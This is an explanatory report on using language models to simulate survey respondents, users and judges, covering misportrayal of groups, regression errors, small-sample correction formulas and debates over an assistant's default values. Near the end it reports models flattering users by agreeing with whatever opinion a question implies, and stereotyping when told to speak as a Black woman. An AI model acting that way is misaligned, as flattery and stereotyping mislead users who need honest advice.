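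Tests with simulated users and model judges can also be useful. In early tests, strong model judges matched people's preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, for maths tutoring and writing documents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes agents that trained with simulated users and also did well in tests with real people. A developer who only wants to know which agent is better doesn't need accurate success rates, as long as the simulator inflates every agent's rate equally. In the shop example, the inflation was unequal because agent A depended more on customers who gave details.

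Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for most comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain to check whether the agents' ranking holds. To learn which populations an agent serves badly, a developer would need to test it with people from each population that will use it and report each group's results separately. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with success rates near 50% takes about 400 conversations per group. If each person does four tasks, that requires 100 people and about 60 hours of their time per population, or somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar.

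Model judges need similar checks. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test for six Asian countries and territories in which local teams wrote the prompts and native raters scored a sample of the answers. The researchers then adjusted the judges' instructions so that the judges' scores would match the raters'. This raised the judges' accuracy on cultural appropriateness by 18.9% relative to the original instructions. Even so, an agent's grade could often range from good to poor depending on the judge.

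Human experts in that project reviewed cases where the judges disagreed. Such a review saves time but misses errors that the judges share. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and each rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Native raters therefore also need to check a random sample of cases where all the judges agree.

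## Whether simulated preferences should replace people's, and which values should be the default

People still disagree about whether simulated answers may replace people's own, and about which values an assistant should express when its user hasn't asked for any in particular. Better measurement can help with these disputes but can't settle them. Even if a simulation reproduced Kenyan opinion perfectly, people could still disagree about whether someone should have asked Kenyans, and whether an assistant in Nairobi should repeat what most Kenyans think.

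### Members of a group and their imitators

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that models tend to describe a group as outsiders see it. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text mentions that someone is blind, the writer may well be sighted. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would think.

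To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, gave 100 free-text answers to each question for each identity. They then used six measures to compare each model's answers with both sets of human answers, which gave 24 comparisons per identity.

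One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely remark on their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. On political questions, the effect persisted for people with impaired vision (27 of 48 comparisons) but not for White people (15 of 48). In one reply about immigration, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border, as though poor eyesight were the main influence on a person's politics. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

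The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 replies, the two GPT models tended to use only three of the five answer categories. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name common among Black men usually made the answers more like those of real Black men, but differences remained.

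The evidence that misportrayal occurs is stronger than the evidence for how large it is, because the six measures overlap and 18 of 24 comparisons are therefore not 18 independent tests. The difference in variety may come partly from the grading, since participants placed their own answers in the five categories while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost variety to training models to predict likely text, but later evidence suggests that instruction tuning removes much of the variety.

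All the participants lived in the United States, so the study doesn't test whether simulated preferences lean Western. But the explanation about who writes the text may apply more strongly to other countries if foreigners write much of the English text about them.

### Matching averages and wrong conclusions

In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT answer as each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies. Each prompt gave the participant's demographic details, party and ideology, and the model rated that person's feelings towards groups such as Muslims and Republicans from 0 to 100. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups roughly matched the order in the human ratings.

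Social scientists usually want more than averages. They might ask whether educated people feel warmer towards immigrants than less educated people of the same age and party. They use regression coefficients to answer such questions. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. The sign was also wrong in 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients. These errors arose on a famous survey of Americans, which should have been an easy test.

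The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but newer models still have a fault that would produce this kind of error. Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini exaggerated how much a person's profile affects their answers, which is what a regression coefficient measures.

After OpenAI updated the model, the same prompt also produced more moderate ratings in July 2023 than it had in April. A researcher who checked the simulation in April could not have relied on that check in July.

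### Questions nobody has asked people

Researchers can measure such errors only by comparing a simulation with human answers, and once they have those answers, they have less need for the simulation. For a new question, they must assume that the model will be as accurate as it was on earlier ones.

Product design is a good place to examine this assumption, because companies constantly ask about things that did not exist before. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, obtained 29 studies that organisations had run on a commercial testing platform, in which 2,073 people chose their preferred designs in 78 tasks. GPT-4.1 picked the people's favourite in 53% of the tasks, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. Random guessing would pick the favourite half of the time when there are two designs, and less often when there are more.

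GPT-4.1's simulated votes were also spread more evenly across the designs than the real votes, whereas models usually show too little disagreement in opinion surveys. A designer who corrected for too little disagreement would have made this simulation worse. All three researchers have ties to the company behind the platform, which sells tests with real people, so they have an interest in the result. Still, even if GPT-5.2's 65% is right, a designer with a new page can't tell whether that page belongs to the 65% or the 35%.

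### Having a say

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish scientific invalidity from epistemic injustice. A simulation is invalid if it fails to capture what it is supposed to study, and unjust if it systematically misrepresents some groups as sources of knowledge.

Wang and colleagues connect this injustice to older practices. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people, asking for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Simulating people repeats the practice even when the answers are right, because the people concerned have no chance to object to the question, raise another subject or change their minds. Opinion polls also give governments information they may not want, and a model trained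 on older text may miss a shift in public opinion. Many survey participants are paid, and they would lose that income if simulations replaced them.

Critics and defenders disagree most clearly about research that could hurt its participants. Some researchers have proposed simulating people at risk of suicide to spare real people a distressing experiment. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* calls this "incredibly risky", because wrong answers about vulnerable people could misdirect their treatment. Wang and colleagues are more willing to weigh the two harms, and accept that sparing people distress can sometimes be a reason to simulate them.

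### Agents that people help to design

Another response is to let people shape the agent that represents them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom on household energy, a subject on which few people have settled views. GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from a survey of their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. If the answers differed, the description was revised and the agent answered again. Participants and agents later answered new scenarios separately.

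Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but when participants and agents answered separately, their answers only partly matched. The agents gave "strong" answers more often than the participants did, and never chose the neutral option, which participants sometimes chose. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when there is little renewable power. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the participant against. The agents' answers were also far more alike than the participants', and they matched the participants' answers best on questions where participants mostly agreed with one another.

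No participant could see this pattern, because each saw only one agent. Participants had also watched their agent's bad answers improve during the interview, and they recognised details they had supplied. Some moved towards the agent's view. One participant wanted discounted energy for struggling households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer mentioned that such households might struggle to shift their use, and the participant concluded that it had captured "everything that I would want".

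Fell calls this an "overtrust engine". Twelve people are too few to show how common it is, and the study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group of people who didn't help design their agents. People's own answers to unfamiliar questions also change from one week to the next, which explains some of the mismatch. But the study gives a reason not to treat a user's approval of an agent as proof that it represents them. If a regulator consulted a million such agents about car charging, it might find a consensus that the public doesn't share.

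### The case for limited use

Anthis and colleagues are among the best-known defenders of simulation, but their current recommendations are modest. They think researchers can already use it in pilot studies, to find problems before a full study, and in exploratory studies, to find ideas worth testing. Errors matter less in these studies because people will answer the questions later. They expect simulations to help replicate old experiments as models improve, and eventually to help with complete studies, including tests of policies too large to try on real people.

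Anthis and colleagues are most encouraged by a study in which Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on representative American samples. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects after an adjustment for measurement error, compared with 84% for ordinary people and 82% for GPT-3.5. Elsewhere they call these figures adjusted correlations, and a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variation. GPT-4 did very well either way, about as well as experts. But the high score for ordinary people suggests that many of the results were easy to guess, and Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the surprising ones, where a simulation would be most useful.

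Even a pilot study can go wrong if the simulated answers vary too little. One of its purposes is to decide how many people the full study needs. To detect a change in an average with a 99% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = (4.29 × standard deviation / change)²

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. In the election surveys of 2016 and 2020, the change was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the study would need a sample of about 300. ChatGPT's simulated answers gave a change of 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, which implies a sample of only about 30. With 30 real people, the study would detect the real change less than a third of the time. Simulation is safer for finding confusing questions than for choosing a sample size, although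 Anthis and colleagues list estimating effect sizes among the uses of a pilot.

Wang and colleagues also accept simulations for pilot studies, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about using simulations for complete studies. Anthis and colleagues hope such studies will help students and researchers in low-income countries who can't afford human participants. Many of those researchers would want to study their own populations, for which simulations have often been less accurate. Anthis and colleagues reply to sceptics in general that only testing can show how well the method can work, and they urge researchers to register a model's predictions publicly before collecting human data. That would answer the objection that the results are invalid, but people could still lose their say.

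### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

One compromise is to simulate many people, ask a few real ones, and use the difference between the real and simulated answers to correct the result. Suppose a pollster simulates 10,000 people and 70% of them support a new tax. The pollster then asks 100 real people, chosen at random, and 50% support it, compared with 68% of the simulated versions of those people. The simulation overstated support by 18 points, so the pollster subtracts 18 from 70 and estimates that 52% support the tax.

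The general formula, rearranged to show where the estimate comes from, is

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people sampled)

In the example, this is 50 + λ × (70 − 68). The pollster sets λ between 0, which ignores the model, and 1, which gives 52%. The estimate starts from the 50% support among the 100 real people, and the model adds at most 2 points because its averages suggest that the sample happened to include slightly too few supporters. If the model had overstated everyone's support by another 10 points, the simulated averages would be 80% and 78%, and the corrected result would be the same.

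In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025, published at the ACL conference in 2026), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested the method on an American diet survey and two questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They used four small models and 100 human answers per question. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| How the model simulated people | No correction | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with the best λ |
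|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic details | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| From personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| After training on the same people's past answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| After training on answers to other surveys | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The abstract gives the error from simulation alone as 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline with no language model. This baseline reused people's answers from an earlier day for the diet survey and used random answers for the other two questions. On average, it did better than all four kinds of simulation.

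Correction reduced the errors to between 2.8% and 5.4%, but mostly because of the human sample, since a random sample of 100 people is unbiased without any model. The model's contribution is more fairly measured by how many extra people's answers it is equivalent to. With the best λ, the 100 answers usually became as informative as 101 to 107, and at most 114. Setting λ to 1 made them less informative than they were without the model. The best values of λ were low, averaging 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for a question about living standards and 0.05 for one about the Supreme Court.

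The gain is small because it depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If the simulated sample is very large and λ is well chosen, 100 people are worth about 100 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and their simulated ones. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would make 100 people worth about 109. Making them worth about 200 would take a correlation of 0.71.

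A single correction for a whole population can also make estimates for part of it worse. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Similarly, a correction based on a mostly American sample could leave the estimate for Nigeria no better or make it worse, so a pollster would need a random sample in each country. The correction also doesn't change the individual simulated answers, so their stereotypes and lack of disagreement remain.

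Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most human answers for correction rather than for training the model. With 1,000 answers to the diet survey, the error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a newer training method, which teaches a model how answers shift between groups and needs 53% to 69% less human data. These methods are useful to a pollster who would have interviewed people anyway, but they don't justify ending the interviews.

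### Human rights and less Western models

How accurately a model simulates a population can't determine what an assistant should advise, because an assistant giving advice isn't standing in for a population. If a model's default values lean Western, a developer could try to make them more representative of the world. Zhou and colleagues asked in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* whether this would bring in views that conflict with human rights.

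They asked five models World Values Survey (WVS) questions and ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched theirs. They then correlated this ranking with the countries' scores on each letter of WEIRD. Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. The table shows each model's average across the five correlations, where 0 means no relationship, and the percentage of its answers judged to be violations.

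| Model | Average correlation | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. In percentage points, that is true only compared with GPT-4. Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen matched GPT-3.5 and had fewer violations than Llama-3. Under the Southeast Asian declaration, BLOOM and Qwen both had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. With only five models, the simplest reading is that GPT-4, probably the most capable, gave the fewest objectionable answers.

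Some of the violations are also doubtful. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the respondent's country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although reporting an abuse doesn't mean approving of it. The judges agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 150 answers. The two researchers who labelled the sample disagreed about some answers, such as not wanting drug addicts as neighbours, and an expert on the Universal Declaration helped settle those cases.

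### A question about wife-beating

The conflict is clearer in answers to single questions, such as the WVS question on whether a man may beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of people answered "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched every country would have to reproduce both figures.

The version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei trained on survey data answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 simulated respondents from 11 countries. On the scale from 1 (never) to 10, the real averages were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o's answers to this question also didn't vary. Both models still matched 79% of the real answers, because most people in the sample chose 1. Qwen 3.5 9B, whose answers varied slightly more than people's, matched only 19%.

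The uniform answer is wrong as a simulation of Kenyans, and the error could do harm. A charity that tested a campaign against domestic violence on these simulated Kenyans would conclude that nobody needed persuading. But the same answer is easy to defend as advice. A woman who asks an assistant whether her husband may hit her is not asking for the average opinion in her country, which includes the opinions of men who hit their wives. The answer is also not merely Western, since the African and Arab charters affirm dignity and equality too.

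The same model can act as an assistant and simulate people if the prompt makes clear which it should do. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state how a population's answers are distributed, the spread on this question almost exactly matched the human spread, but accuracy across all six questions fell by 12 percentage points. Developers therefore don't have to train an assistant to condone violence so that researchers can study people who do.

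### Choosing a default

If a developer gave every user the same default values, users would know what to expect, and someone in danger would get the same protection in every country. But few everyday questions involve a basic right. Reasonable people disagree about whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, for example, and a single default would favour one side of that disagreement everywhere. Many of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed preferred something other than the secular, self-expressive answers that models usually give.

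Zhou and colleagues suggest using Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. The principles could include human rights, and the public could help write them. Zhou and colleagues expect this to only partly resolve the tension. A list of rights can rule out some answers, but it leaves open most questions about family, religion and work.

Adapting to the user would deal with those questions better. An assistant that knows a grieving user is religious, for example, can offer comfort that draws on their faith. But a developer who infers values from a user's country or language will often be wrong, because people within a country disagree so much, as Kenyans do about wife-beating. Adapting also risks stereotyping. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to speak as a Black woman, some of its replies began "Hey girl!".

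Using only the values a user has stated avoids much of this guesswork, but it can lead a model to flatter the user. Anthis and colleagues describe how models tend to agree with whatever opinion a question implies, for example that the user should go to a restaurant instead of a film, or the reverse. A user who wants advice may need to hear a reason against their own view.

An assistant could also set out several views and let the user choose. This respects disagreement without guessing who the user is, and it suits people who are undecided. One of Fell's participants complained that the agent's firm answer missed their "50/50 grey area view". The best argument against this approach is that some questions don't deserve balance. For example, a plain no would be better than a list of reasons for and against hitting one's wife. Someone also has to choose which views to include, and Zhang and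 colleagues found that models asked for diverse values often leave out traditional ones.

A range of views is also of little use once an agent has to act, because the agent can't both accept and decline a job offer. But it can ask the user first. At the start of Fell's study, all participants preferred an agent that would advise them and act only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence once they trusted it.
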